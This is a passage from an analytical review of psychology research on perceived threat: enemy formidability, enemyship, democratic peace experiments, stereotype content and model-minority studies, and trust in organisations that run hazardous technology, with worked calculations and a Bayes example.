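In these experiments, capability came from equipment. A knife makes its holder more dangerous whether or not he is good with it, so the results are not direct evidence about competence. Participants also estimated the man's height, not how dangerous he was, and nobody told them that he was hostile. A man holding a gun may have seemed both more willing and more able to use violence, and either impression could have made him seem bigger.

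### Leaders, allies and weak positions

Holbrook and Fessler (2013), in *Sizing up the threat*, applied the idea to a real enemy group. In four studies, they showed Americans a photograph of a supposed terrorist's face and asked them to estimate his height, size and muscularity. They ran the first study just after the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death and the second about a year later. In both, participants who had the killing in mind judged the man to be smaller or weaker. In the other two studies, reminders of terrorist leaders' successes had the opposite effect.

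Participants seem to have judged one member's body by the fortunes of his whole organisation, even though the man in the photograph had not lost a fight or gained a weapon. This goes well beyond the weapons experiments, where the man himself held the weapon.

It is also the closest that the formidability studies come to competence, since an effective leader achieves what he sets out to do. But participants learned of the leaders' ability through their victories, which repeats the problem with the stories that Wojciszke and colleagues used in 1998. Participants who imagined a larger terrorist may have been reacting to good leadership or simply to his side's victories. The killing of bin Laden is even harder to interpret, because it deprived the enemy of a leader and showed Americans what their own forces could do.

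The second of these effects fits the hypothesis, since formidability is relative. An opponent who would easily beat one man may have no chance against five. In *Friends Shrink Foes*, Fessler and Holbrook (2013) report that men with comrades beside them imagine an opponent as less physically formidable. Holbrook et al. (2017), in *Gulliver's Politics*, note that people also imagine a smaller opponent when they have been moving in time with others or believe they have supernatural support.

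Being in a weak position has the opposite effect. In the two studies in *Bound to Lose*, young men whom the researchers had tied up or made unsteady on their feet imagined a larger and more muscular antagonist. The men who were tied up also thought of themselves as smaller. All the participants came from one Southern California university or the area around it, and they judged only angry male faces, so the result may not apply to women or to calmer opponents.

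Sacchi et al. (2009) measured perceived threat directly, rather than through imagined size. They studied its relation to *entitativity*, the degree to which a collection of people seems to be a single real unit. In two surveys, Americans and Italians who saw their own nation as more of a unit also felt that it gave them more security. In a third study, participants played a role in a fictitious international situation in which their group was made to seem more or less united. Greater unity made them feel safer and see the other group as less threatening, though the other group had not changed.

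*Terrorism as Coalitional Predation* argues that people assessing a hostile group need to consider its size and cohesion, because a large, cohesive group can keep up an attack for longer. Neither quality requires intelligence, and a mob may have plenty of both.

Some influences on imagined size have more to do with intent than with capability. Holbrook et al. report that people imagine members of groups they stereotype as violent as having larger bodies. A reputation for violence is mainly a reason to expect an attack, and only partly a reason to expect it to succeed. So if participants imagine a man as large, researchers can't tell from this alone whether they think he is capable or hostile.

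*Racial Bias in Judgments of Physical Size and Formidability* (Wilson et al.) found that people judged young Black men to be more physically formidable than young white men, and that this came from bias rather than accurate observation. The biased judgements contributed to perceived threat and led participants to see more justification for using force against hypothetical Black suspects. The height estimates in the weapons experiments do not show whether misjudging someone's size has these effects.

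### Powerful enemies and loss of control

Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild argue in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010) that people who feel less control over their surroundings compensate by attributing exaggerated influence to their enemies. On this view, even reading about hurricanes could make an enemy seem more powerful, though, unlike being tied to a chair, it gives a person no good reason to expect to lose a fight.

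In 1969, the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker wrote that people may find it less frightening to blame a single enemy than to accept that no precaution can fully protect them from illness, financial loss or fatal accidents. Pacific Standard's *The Comforting Notion of an All-Powerful Enemy* explains that people can define and analyse an enemy, and perhaps defeat him. They cannot do that with bad luck. The enemy has to seem powerful, because a feeble one couldn't plausibly cause so much misfortune.

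Sullivan and colleagues ran four studies of personal and political enemies. In the first, people who generally felt they had little control over their lives attributed more influence to a personal enemy after being reminded of outside hazards that had nothing to do with what the enemy could actually do. On this account, a worker worried about a recession might become convinced that a rival at the office is behind everything that goes wrong for him.

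This reverses the usual order, in which people notice that someone is powerful and then become afraid. Crediting an enemy with more influence should make that enemy seem more threatening, but if Becker is right, it should also make people feel less exposed to everything else, so their overall fear could fall.

Motro and Sullivan later argued in *Could two negative emotions be a positive?* that research on enemyship had focused on beliefs and neglected emotions, especially anger. They proposed that anger at an enemy combines with anxiety about a threat to affect how much control people feel they have. Anger may matter because it inclines people to confront an enemy, whereas anxiety inclines them to avoid one.

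Someone may be influential because he is rich or well connected rather than intelligent, but in some cases influence and intelligence are hard to separate. The political enemies discussed in *Searching for the root of all evil* include the targets of conspiracy theories that credit one person with control over large parts of society. Anyone who secretly ran a country would need to be an exceptional planner, so people who adopt such a theory for the comfort of a single explanation may also come to believe that the enemy is very cunning. However, the study of personal enemies measured influence rather than cunning.

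### Capability and intent between states

The public's judgements of foreign threats matter because many people have a say in whether their government goes to war. Researchers can study these judgements by describing an invented country and changing its government or history without changing its weapons. According to Singer's formula, changes to the government or history should affect perceived threat differently from changes to the weapons.

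However, changing only one may be hard. In *Images in International Relations*, Herrmann, Voss and colleagues (1997) theorized that people's image of another country depends on how they perceive their relationship with it, including whether its goals conflict with theirs and how powerful it is. They treated these images as schemata, or sets of beliefs that go together in the mind. If they are right, someone who learns that a country is hostile may also assume that it is strong, even if nobody has mentioned its army.

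A second experiment, *Images and policy preferences* (1997), varied the history between two countries and how much their cultures differed. Participants in a simulated international conflict chose policies on a scale from cooperation to confrontation. A hostile history led them to view the opponent more negatively and choose more confrontational policies. The experimenter had not made the opponent any more powerful, so participants were responding to something close to perceived intent.

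*Identity, Power, and Threat Perception* (Rousseau and Garcia-Retamero, 2007) describes a long-running disagreement about what makes people feel threatened by another group. Realist scholars of international relations argue that people feel threatened when the other group is more powerful than their own. Social constructivists, who emphasise shared ideas over material resources, argue that people feel less threatened by a group with which they share an identity.

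Both could be partly right, because in Singer's formula extra capability adds little to the threat when hostile intent is low. If people see a powerful neighbour as part of their own group and think it has almost no hostile intent, its power would frighten them only slightly.

Tomz and Weeks (2013) provide the best evidence in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*. They ran survey experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom in which respondents read about a foreign country that was close to developing nuclear weapons. The descriptions were identical except that some said the country was a democracy and others said it was not. Respondents were substantially less willing to support military strikes against the democracy.

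Tomz and Weeks also looked at the reasons. When the country approaching nuclear capability was a democracy like their own, respondents saw it as less of a threat and thought it more wrong to attack. Different expectations about the cost of a strike or its chances of success explained little of the effect.

Shared government therefore makes power less frightening, but the experiment cannot show whether the bomb itself adds any fear of a fellow democracy, because every respondent read about a country on the verge of having one. Testing this would require some respondents to read about a democracy with no weapons programme. A shared form of government is also only one part of a shared identity, since two countries may both hold elections and still dislike each other.

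Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate But Unequal*, proposed that the respondents were really reacting to race. In their view, Americans who read the word "democracy" picture a mostly white country, and this makes them reluctant to attack it. Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, replied by dividing the effect into two paths:

Total effect of democracy on support for war = α × β + γ

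Here α is how much the word "democracy" increases the belief that the population is mostly white, β is how much that belief changes support for war, and γ is the word's effect on support that doesn't involve race. If the word raised the share of respondents who pictured a mostly white country by 20 percentage points (α = 0.2), and picturing a mostly white country lowered support by 10 points (β = −10), race would account for a 2-point fall in support. Race accounts for none of the effect if either α or β is zero.

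Tomz and Weeks found little sign of either. They re-examined an earlier survey by Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, in which respondents had written what they thought the country was like. Two researchers coded the answers without knowing which description each respondent had read. They found no mention of skin colour in hundreds of entries, and fewer than one respondent in twenty had used words such as "Middle Eastern". In the experiments by Rathbun and his coauthors, respondents were also not significantly more willing to attack a mostly nonwhite country than a mostly white one.

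However, when Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey asked directly, respondents did think the democracy was more likely to have been mostly white. Tomz and Weeks suggest that the question itself prompted the guess. Even so, the dispute shows that results can depend heavily on details a researcher leaves out of a description. An experiment on clever enemies would have the same problem, since readers might assume that a clever enemy is also rich or well armed.

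### From strength to intelligence

These experiments varied weapons, the fortunes of leaders, the participants' own position or the political character of a state. None varied an enemy's cleverness alone. Landy and colleagues varied competence alone, but they measured impressions rather than perceived threat.

If the mind sums up every advantage in a fight as body size, as the formidability hypothesis holds, a cunning opponent should seem larger than a slow-witted one with the same weapons. Some indirect evidence suggests that people associate size with ability. *Size, skills, and suffrage* cites earlier findings that people see tall men as more competent and more like leaders than short men. Fessler and colleagues cite a 1968 study of how a man's perceived academic status distorts estimates of his height.

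But neither finding is about enemies. Tall people tend to have more successful careers, so people may associate height with ability just because they have seen the two together. Fessler and colleagues also distinguish high status gained through dominance, which rests on force or the threat of it, from prestige, which others freely grant for accomplishments. They expect people to represent both kinds of status as physical size. If so, someone who pictures a famous physicist as tall may simply admire him, and a researcher who measured only imagined height could mistake that admiration for fear.

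Some advantages may also not make people imagine an enemy as physically stronger. *Spiritual over physical formidability determines willingness to fight and sacrifice through loyalty* reports that spiritual formidability mattered more than physical formidability for the will to fight in populations studied in the Middle East, Europe and North America. If people can treat strength of spirit as separate from strength of body, they may be able to treat cleverness as separate too. They could then see a mastermind as very dangerous and still imagine him as physically small.

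Campbell Seremetis's dissertation at the University of Chicago deals more directly with beliefs about how an enemy thinks. Seremetis places beliefs about an adversary's judgement on a spectrum of perceived irrationality, argues that these beliefs change which kinds of diplomatic bargaining people prefer, and tests the consequences in an experiment. But irrationality differs from a lack of intelligence, since a brilliant strategist may be reckless. A preference about how to negotiate also differs from a judgement of danger.

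The kitchen knife was useful because it adds to danger without bringing a big man to mind, and the same is probably true of a talent for planning. Researchers could therefore test intelligence more directly by describing two equally hostile men with the same weapon, one a gifted planner and the other a poor one, and ending the story before any attack. They would need to say how rich each man was and how many friends he had, so that readers did not guess. They would also need to ask separately how large the man seemed, how likely he was to do harm and how afraid the reader felt.

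## Surveys of groups seen as clever but unfriendly

Surveys can record what people already think and feel about real groups they consider clever, whereas experiments can use invented enemies. The answers show what respondents believe, or what they think their society believes, not what the groups are like.

### Ratings of competence and warmth

Fiske and colleagues surveyed nine samples of Americans to test the stereotype content model. To avoid picking groups that suited their theory, they first asked 31 people in Massachusetts which types of people society sorts into groups, and took most of their 23 groups from the answers. Then 73 students and 38 other adults rated every group from 1 to 5 on competence traits such as "intelligent" and "confident" and warmth traits such as "sincere" and "good natured". The researchers asked them how American society viewed each group, because people may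 be reluctant to admit their own prejudices.

The researchers statistically sorted the groups into clusters with similar ratings. In both samples, one cluster scored higher for competence than for warmth. It contained Asian people, Black professionals, businesswomen, feminists, Jewish people, northerners and rich people. The students gave this cluster an average of 4.04 for competence and 3.12 for warmth, and the other adults gave it 3.78 and 2.94. In a second survey, with 148 students and a revised list, the corresponding cluster contained Asian people, educated people, Jewish people, men, professionals and rich people. It averaged 4.29 for competence and 3.23 for warmth.

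"Unfriendly" is too strong for most of these groups. Their warmth ratings were close to 3, the middle of the scale, and well above the 2.42 that participants in the second survey gave poor people, homeless people and welfare recipients. Rich people came closest to being seen as both clever and unfriendly. Participants in five further samples, ranging from students in Colorado to residents of a Chicago retirement home, rated them 4.34 for competence but only 2.48 for warmth.

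Educated people were the only group on these lists that respondents might define by its learning. Their competence rating exceeded their warmth rating by 0.71 points, less than half the gap for rich people (1.60). In the preliminary work for that survey, 36% of the students asked named "educated" as a group they belonged to. Yet educated people did not fall in the well-liked cluster with students, Christians and the middle class. Respondents may have thought that society sees educated people as a little cold, but the gap doesn't prove this, since very high competence with ordinary warmth would produce the same gap.

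The second survey also included drug dealers, whom respondents rated 1.45 for warmth and 2.31 for competence. Their warmth score was so far below the others that the researchers left them out of the remaining analyses. Drug dealers are probably the group on the list that respondents would most expect to hurt somebody, and respondents considered them incompetent. The feared groups in Landy's dissertation also had low competence ratings.

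### Success, rivalry and the order of the ratings

Respondents also rated each group's status, meaning how prestigious its members' jobs were and how well they did economically. In the second survey, status and competence had a correlation of 0.98 across groups (on a scale from −1 to 1), so ranking the groups by status would give almost the same order as ranking them by competence. Fiske and colleagues had removed a question about education from the status scale to keep the two measures separate, but this made no difference.

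The researchers point out that respondents treated a group's success as a sign of ability, when they could have attributed it to inherited position, luck or cheating and thought the group quite stupid. In the team's earlier work, respondents had rated Black people as a whole in the middle of the scales for both competence and warmth. When the researchers asked about Black professionals and poor Black people separately, respondents placed the professionals with other groups seen as competent and poor Black people with poor white people.

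The groups rated as clever in these surveys are nearly always prosperous. Someone who dislikes such a group may dislike its wealth rather than its intelligence, and the ratings cannot distinguish the two. The researchers also accept that a correlation cannot show which belief came first. People may infer ability from success, or they may believe that a group succeeded because it was able.

Perceived warmth depended more on rivalry. Respondents considered, for example, whether giving resources to a group would leave less for people like themselves. Among the students in the first survey, groups that seemed to compete more also seemed colder, with a correlation of −0.68 between competition and warmth across groups. Within each student's answers, the correlation averaged only −0.22, and it was positive for a minority of students.

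Fiske and colleagues suspect a halo effect in that minority. Each respondent had 598 questions, and some may have hurried through by giving the groups they favoured higher ratings on everything. When the second survey gave each respondent only half the groups, the average correlation strengthened to −0.31. A halo effect caused by fatigue is little evidence of how people judge clever strangers.

Compensation is harder to identify. Respondents rated a long series of groups, which invites comparison, and they rated roughly half the groups in the first survey high on either competence or warmth and low on the other. But they rated poor people low on both, and the mainstream groups to which most of them belonged almost equally high on both (3.78 for competence and 3.79 for warmth). If seeming competent always made a group seem less warm, the mainstream groups would have seemed cold too. Perceived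 rivalry could also explain why the successful groups seemed colder, even if respondents didn't compare groups.

### Envy, resentment or fear

In a fourth study, researchers asked 55 students, 50 of them women, about the groups from the second survey, except drug dealers. The students answered the question "As viewed by society, does this group make your group feel...?" for each of 24 emotions. The researchers combined the emotions that tended to go together into four scales, each running from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

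| How respondents had placed the groups | Admiration | Envy | Pity | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent but less warm (such as professionals and rich people) | 2.82 | 2.58 | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Competent and warm (such as students and the middle class) | 2.72 | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Warm but less competent (such as elderly and disabled people) | 2.29 | 1.03 | 3.66 | 1.70 |
| Neither competent nor warm (such as homeless people) | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.39 | 2.50 |

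The competent but less warm groups aroused far more envy than any others, as the model predicts. Even so, these groups aroused slightly more admiration than envy, and both averages were below the middle of the scale. The envy scale contained only "envious" and "jealous". "Resentful" belonged to the contempt scale, along with "angry", "disgusted" and "hateful", and the competent groups scored low on that scale.

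The questionnaire included the words "fearful", "tense" and "anxious", but the researchers dropped them because the answers did not go consistently with any of the four scales from one group to the next. Fear is therefore missing from the model partly because of how the researchers built their scales. Respondents may still have reported fear of the groups they considered clever, but the published averages don't show whether they did.

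Fiske and colleagues nevertheless regard envious prejudice as especially dangerous. They note that anti-Semites often believe in conspiracies that credit Jewish people with enormous economic and social influence, so agreeing that Jewish people are extraordinarily clever may reflect prejudice rather than respect. In their view, many Germans who had lost status and power came to see Jewish people as an enemy so powerful that they had to destroy it. The surveys did not test this interpretation, but it resembles Sullivan's account, in which people who feel they have lost control exaggerate an enemy's influence.

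In *The BIAS Map*, the same team, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, later studied how people are inclined to treat such groups. They ran two correlational studies with 616 participants, including a representative American sample, and two experiments with another 350. Perceived warmth determined people's active tendencies. The warmer a group seemed, the less inclined people were to harass it and the more inclined they were to help it. Perceived competence determined passive tendencies, which take less effort than attacking or helping.

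On this account, people are inclined to harass a clever but cold group because they think it cold, and its cleverness does not add to that inclination. Motro and Sullivan also argued that anxious people tend to avoid an enemy, which would make harassment an odd response to fear. The inclination to harass therefore suggests hostility more than fear, although people who report it in a questionnaire may never act on it.

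### When another group's ability costs something

A successful group can seem threatening without seeming hostile. If a university has 100 places and a gifted applicant wins one, somebody else misses out, even if the gifted applicant wishes the others well. Singer's formula would not count this as a threat, because it requires hostile intent. Maddux, Galinsky and colleagues (2008), in *When Being a Model Minority Is Good . . . and Bad*, tested whether this kind of competition explains hostility towards Asian Americans, whom many Americans regard as unusually able and hard-working. They used the term *realistic threat* for the belief that another group endangers the success, status or welfare of one's own.

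The survey had 99 respondents, all students at Ohio State University and none of Asian descent. They rated how typical eight favourable traits, including "intelligent", "mathematical" and "hardworking", and nine unfavourable ones, such as "cold" and "selfish", were of Asian Americans. They then reported how often they felt various emotions towards Asian Americans, from 1 (never) to 6 (always). Twelve further statements measured realistic threat, for example that Asian Americans made it harder for others to get good jobs or into good schools.

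Students who believed more strongly in the favourable traits also felt more threatened (a correlation of 0.35). They reported more hostility (0.27), envy (0.28) and fear (0.20), but not reliably more admiration. These correlations are fairly weak. A correlation of 0.27 means that differences in one answer account for about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in the other.

Maddux and colleagues then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Here the question is whether the belief in high ability goes with hostility because it goes with a sense of threat. Realistic threat had a correlation of 0.64 with hostility. With the belief held constant, the link between threat and hostility is:

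(0.64 − 0.35 × 0.27) / (1 − 0.35²) ≈ 0.62

Multiplying this by 0.35, the link between the belief and threat, gives about 0.22, the part of the original 0.27 that runs through perceived threat. Only 0.05 remains. The table shows the same calculation for all three emotions, using the published correlations.

| Emotion towards Asian Americans | Average (1 to 6) | Correlation with belief in favourable traits | Part running through threat | Remainder |
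|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 2.18 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Fear | 1.48 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Envy | 2.16 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Threat explains most of the link with hostility and much of the link with fear, but little of the link with envy. Maddux and colleagues likewise found statistically significant mediation for hostility and fear, and only marginal mediation for envy. They report that none of the links remained significant after accounting for threat, which is surprising for envy because the remaining link in the table is large.

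This is one of the few surveys to measure fear separately, and the students reported very little of it. Their average fear rating was 1.48, between "never" and the next point on the scale, while admiration averaged 3.41. On average, they did not feel very threatened either. Their agreement with the threat statements averaged 3.05, below the neutral point of 4. The results describe how the more hostile students differed from the rest, but most of the students were not very hostile.

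Some of the threat statements also come close to expressing hostility. A student who agrees that Asian Americans have "more economic power than they deserve" is voicing resentment, which was one of the eight emotions in the hostility scale. The link between threat and hostility may be strong partly because the two scales measure some of the same feelings.

The causal order is uncertain too. The analysis assumes that believing a group is capable makes people feel threatened, which then makes them hostile. Maddux and colleagues acknowledge that feeling threatened may instead lead people to see the group as competent. For example, students who have just missed a scholarship might decide that the winners are formidably clever, which would produce the same correlations in the survey.

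The unfavourable traits predicted threat more strongly than the favourable ones did, with a correlation of 0.67. They included "cunning" and "sly", which both describe cleverness used with bad intentions. Students who attributed more of the favourable traits to Asian Americans also attributed more of the unfavourable ones (a correlation of 0.35), whereas a halo effect would have produced a negative correlation. The pattern looks like compensation, but it could also arise because some students agree more readily with any stereotype.

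### Experiments with a rival

Maddux and colleagues ran three experiments to address the problem of causal order. In the first, 76 students at Northwestern University read that their university might lose federal money to an unnamed university, depending on how the two sets of students compared. Half read that the rival's students were more ambitious, hard-working, intelligent, obedient, self-disciplined and serious than they were. The others read that the rival's students were more athletic, creative, musical, fun-loving, outgoing and loyal. No participant was told the rival students' ethnicity.

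The students who read about hard-working and intelligent rivals felt more threatened than those who read about the other rivals (2.36 compared with 1.85 on a five-point scale, d of about 0.5). They also felt less warmly towards their rivals (60 compared with 73 on a hundred-point scale, d of about 0.6). This supports the idea that people see a group's competence as a mark against it when the group might beat them in a contest. But the two descriptions differed in more than competence, because the researchers described the other rivals as "outgoing", "fun-loving" and "loyal", which are friendly traits. This may explain some of the difference in warmth.

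The next experiment asked 40 white students to imagine a chemistry class in which most of their classmates were Asian American and the professor graded students against one another. Each had to share a project and a grade with a partner called either Yoshi or Jamal. The researchers expected stereotypes to lead students to see Yoshi as a help and Jamal as a handicap in competing with the rest of the class. Afterwards, students partnered with Yoshi rated their feelings towards Asian Americans in general at 79 out of 100, compared with 62 for those partnered with Jamal (d of about 0.8).

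The experiment had no neutral condition, so it could not show whether students felt colder towards Asian Americans as rivals or warmer towards them after imagining one as an ally. Either effect would fit the idea that people welcome supposed ability in allies and dislike it in opponents, as with the surgeon and the burglar, though here nobody intended any harm.

The last experiment came closest to varying competence alone. Ninety-two students of European descent took a quiz, believing that they would earn 20 dollars instead of 10 if they beat an earlier participant. The computer described this opponent as either Asian or white, and the quiz covered either science or popular culture. An Asian opponent competed for the same money in both subjects, but the stereotype made the opponent seem stronger in science.

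Students who faced an Asian opponent in science felt the least warmth towards Asian Americans afterwards, with an average rating of 64 out of 100. The average was 71 for those who faced an Asian opponent in popular culture, and 74 and 77 in the two conditions with a white opponent. Students' feelings about five other groups, including professors and elderly people, did not differ reliably between conditions, so a general bad mood does not explain the result.

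Maddux and colleagues report that the difference between 64 and 71 was highly significant. But their published averages and standard deviations imply that, with about 45 students in the two conditions, a difference of that size would turn up by chance about one time in six. The same check reproduces the reported results of the other two experiments fairly closely, so the strength of this result is in doubt. The researchers also did not ask how good the students expected their opponent to be at science, or how threatened they felt by him.

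## Studies of trust in organisations that run dangerous technology

People resent ability in a rival who might take their job or prize money, but they have good reason to want it in a company that runs a nearby nuclear power station, because its mistakes could kill them. Greater competence in such an operator should therefore lower perceived threat, which researchers in this field call *perceived risk*. Surveys suggest that it usually does, but the link is weak, and few of the survey questions measure the operator's skill on its own.

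### How people rate hazards

In the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues wanted to know why people worry about some technologies far more than the death statistics would suggest. Slovic summarised their *psychometric method* in *Science* in 1987. Participants rate how risky they consider each hazard on a long list that includes motorcycles, surgery and nuclear power. They also rate its characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether the harm comes at once or years later. The researchers then average the ratings for each hazard and combine scales that rise and fall together into a few underlying factors.

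Two factors account for most of the differences in how people rate hazards. A hazard scores high on the *dread* factor if it seems frightening, uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many people at once. It scores high on the *unknown* factor if it seems new, unfamiliar, invisible and slow to show its effects. Perceived risk is closely related to dread and much less to the unknown factor. In an early study, students, club members and risk experts rated thirty activities and technologies on nine scales, and all three groups put nuclear power at or near the undesirable end of every scale.

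None of the nine scales concerned the operator. On the control scale, respondents rated how far people exposed to a hazard could avoid death through their own skill or diligence, which a motorcyclist can do to some extent but someone living near a reactor cannot. The operator's competence could affect the ratings only indirectly, if respondents who thought reactor crews were careless also thought a catastrophe more likely. Because "nuclear power" is a single item on the list, the method cannot distinguish a well-run plant from a badly run one.

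Changes in risk ratings after an accident are hard to interpret. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared two small surveys, one from just before the 1986 accident and one from just after. Dread of nuclear power and the feeling that people understood its risks both rose, while perceived severity fell. Respondents may have dreaded nuclear power more because they now thought its operators were inept, or because they thought nobody could control it. The scales do not distinguish between these reasons.

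### How closely trust follows perceived risk

Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked about the authorities directly in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, a survey of 1,070 people, mostly students in Germany and the Netherlands and paid online participants in the United States. Each person rated 33 hazards on seven-point scales for the risk to their country and for their confidence in the authorities regulating the hazard. They also rated how much personal control they had, from 1 (much less than they would like) through 4 (the right amount) to 7 (much more than they would like). The table shows the average ratings for five technologies that most people don't run themselves.

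| Technology | Perceived risk | Confidence in the authorities | Personal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 4.57 | 3.85 | 2.10 |
| Commercial aviation | 3.27 | 4.30 | 3.00 |
| Surgery | 3.20 | 5.11 | 3.26 |
| Railways | 2.56 | 4.82 | 3.15 |
| Hydroelectric power | 2.52 | 4.38 | 2.77 |

Participants considered nuclear power the riskiest of these and had the least confidence in its regulators. But even an excellent surgeon has to cut the patient open, and participants considered surgery riskier than dams even though they had more confidence in the authorities that regulate it.

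Participants with more confidence in the authorities perceived less risk. The correlation was −0.22, so confidence accounts for about 5% of the variance in perceived risk between people. The link was about as weak within each person's answers. When a participant's confidence in a hazard's regulators was one standard deviation higher, their risk rating was about 0.16 standard deviations lower.

Pauer and colleagues set out to repeat a well-known study from 2000, in which Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 students about 25 hazards. Trust had mattered most for hazards that the students felt they knew little about, as one would expect if people rely on experts to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the larger study by Pauer and colleagues, trust was instead slightly more closely linked to perceived risk among people who felt well informed (−0.18) than among those who did not (−0.15). An unplanned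 analysis suggested that trust matters a little more when people feel they lack control, as airline passengers do, but this difference was just as small.

The question about confidence also doesn't measure trust in competence alone. Pauer and colleagues treat it as a measure of trust in the authorities' ability, but a respondent who thought the inspectors were skilled and corrupt would also have reported little confidence in them.

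Lam, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Trust in Government and Effective Nuclear Safety Governance in Great Britain*, surveyed 1,007 people and found that those who saw more risk in new nuclear power also considered the government less trustworthy, but either belief could have led to the other. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, acknowledges that most research on the subject has this weakness. He also concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and with the people surveyed.

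### Trust in values and confidence in ability

A villager might feel safe near a chemical plant because the manager is a neighbour who cares about the village as much as she does, or because the plant has run for twenty years without a leak. Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher separated these two reasons to cooperate in their 2003 *trust, confidence and cooperation model*. The first is *trust*, which depends on whether people think the organisation shares their values, and the second is *confidence*, which depends on how well it has performed.

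Earle (2010), in *Trust in Risk Management*, reviewed the research in these terms and added constraints on the organisation's future actions as another basis for confidence. The villager who thinks the owners are greedy can still have confidence in the plant if an independent inspector can close it. Singer's formula omits such constraints, although they can make an organisation safer without changing its skill or motives.

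Some researchers consider the link between trust and perceived risk strong enough to make trust the key to communicating about hazards, while others consider it too weak to be useful. According to Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model*, an analysis of the evidence supported neither side. The strength of the link seemed to depend mainly on whether people saw the issue as morally important and how much they thought they knew about it. The role of moral importance is easy to believe, since someone who objects to genetically modified food on principle will not change their mind on hearing that the laboratory is competent. The role of knowledge looks weaker because Pauer and colleagues failed to replicate the original finding.

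In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) varied advisers' values and ability separately. They asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as rock climbing and mining, with advice from a government agency and a consumer organisation. One adviser's figures typically missed the true risk by about 5% and the other's by about 20%. The students learned this over 16 rounds in which they saw the right answer, then made 16 more estimates without it. They also read that one adviser agreed with them on five statements, such as "money matters more than most things", and that the other disagreed on all five.

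The researchers scored relative trust from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning equal trust in the two advisers. The more accurate adviser scored about 0.6 when trust was measured by whose advice participants followed, and slightly less when participants said how much they trusted each adviser. Accuracy and shared values both increased trust. So did being of the same sex and age group as the participant, even though this is not evidence of competence.

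Participants could have relied much more on the more accurate adviser. If two unbiased advisers make independent errors, the best estimate weights each by the inverse square of its typical error. An adviser with errors a quarter as large should therefore get 16 times the weight, a score of about 0.94. Sixteen rounds of feedback may have been too few for participants to learn how much more accurate one adviser was.

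An adviser's accuracy raised participants' trust by about the same amount whether or not the adviser shared their values. If people multiplied the two, accuracy would have raised trust more when values were shared. In Landy's experiments, by contrast, a stranger's competence counted for much more if the stranger was moral. But 152 people is a small sample for detecting an interaction, and an adviser who disagrees about money is not immoral in the way a con artist is.

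Outside the laboratory, people seem to separate ability from values much less. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2003) analysed attitudes to the British government's regulation of five risks. They statistically grouped questions that people tended to answer alike, and found the same two groups for every risk. One group contained the questions about competence, care, fairness and openness, and Poortinga and Pidgeon called it general trust. The other concerned scepticism about how the government makes and carries out its risk policies.

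This looks like a halo effect. Few people have watched a regulator at work, so someone who thinks it cares about the public may assume it is also good at its job. When people in a survey rate a regulator as incompetent, their ratings may therefore reflect what they think of its motives. In the London experiment, by contrast, participants had seen how accurate each adviser was.

British attitudes at the time suggest plenty of doubt about motives. Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low* describes a July 2002 survey of 1,547 adults, in which about 300 people answered detailed questions on each of five risks, including radioactive waste and radiation from mobile phones. Sixty per cent agreed that funders' interests often put scientists' independence at risk. MrWeb's *Trust in the Government Low in UK* (2003) reports from the same survey that 35% trusted the government even a little to tell the truth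 about radioactive waste, and 31% about genetically modified food.

A safety regulator's competence also has more than one part. In *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, White and Johnson (2010) propose that people consider how well an organisation can tell safe situations from dangerous ones, whether it assumes danger when it is unsure, and how open it is with the public. Three experiments and four surveys supported the model. An inspector who closed a plant at every odd reading would never miss a real leak, but out of caution rather than skill. People who live near the plant might still prefer him to a colleague who was better at recognising real leaks but sometimes let the plant keep running when unsure.

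### Errors and dishonesty

People can lose trust in an organisation's values without losing confidence in its ability, or the reverse, and they respond differently in each case. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, ran two studies in which participants judged an accountant applying for a job. She was accused of filing a false tax return for a client, either because she did not know the rules or because she chose to break them. She regained more trust by apologising when the charge was ignorance, and by denying it when the charge was dishonesty.

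An apology admits a fault and promises improvement. People readily believe that someone who lacked knowledge can learn, so the promise is credible when the fault was ignorance. Admitting dishonesty mainly confirms that the person is dishonest, which casts doubt on the promise. Kurt Dirks, a co-author of the research, says in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, Washington University in St. Louis' account of it for the public, that people give the dishonest act more weight than any later show of repentance.

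It can be reasonable to give a lie more weight than a mistake. Capable people make mistakes, so one mistake is weak evidence of incompetence. Honest people seldom lie about anything serious, so one such lie is strong evidence of dishonesty. A year without a lie is only weak evidence of honesty, because dishonest people also tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing, which is most of the time.

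Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much difference this can make:

New odds = old odds × (chance of the event if the company is good ÷ chance of the event if it is bad)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a resident thinks the local power company is 80% likely to be competent and 80% likely to be honest, odds of 4 to 1 in each case. A competent company has a 20% chance of a serious error in any year, and an incompetent one has a 60% chance. An honest company has a 1% chance of being caught in a lie, and a dishonest one has a 30% chance.

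| | Belief that the company is competent, after one error | Belief that it is honest, after one lie |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 80% | 80% |
| Just after | 57% | 12% |
| After two clean years | 84% | 21% |
| After ten clean years | over 99% | 81% |

Two years without an error more than restore the company's reputation for competence, but restoring its reputation for honesty takes ten years. This difference is entirely due to how rarely honest companies lie, since the resident in this example has no special aversion to liars.

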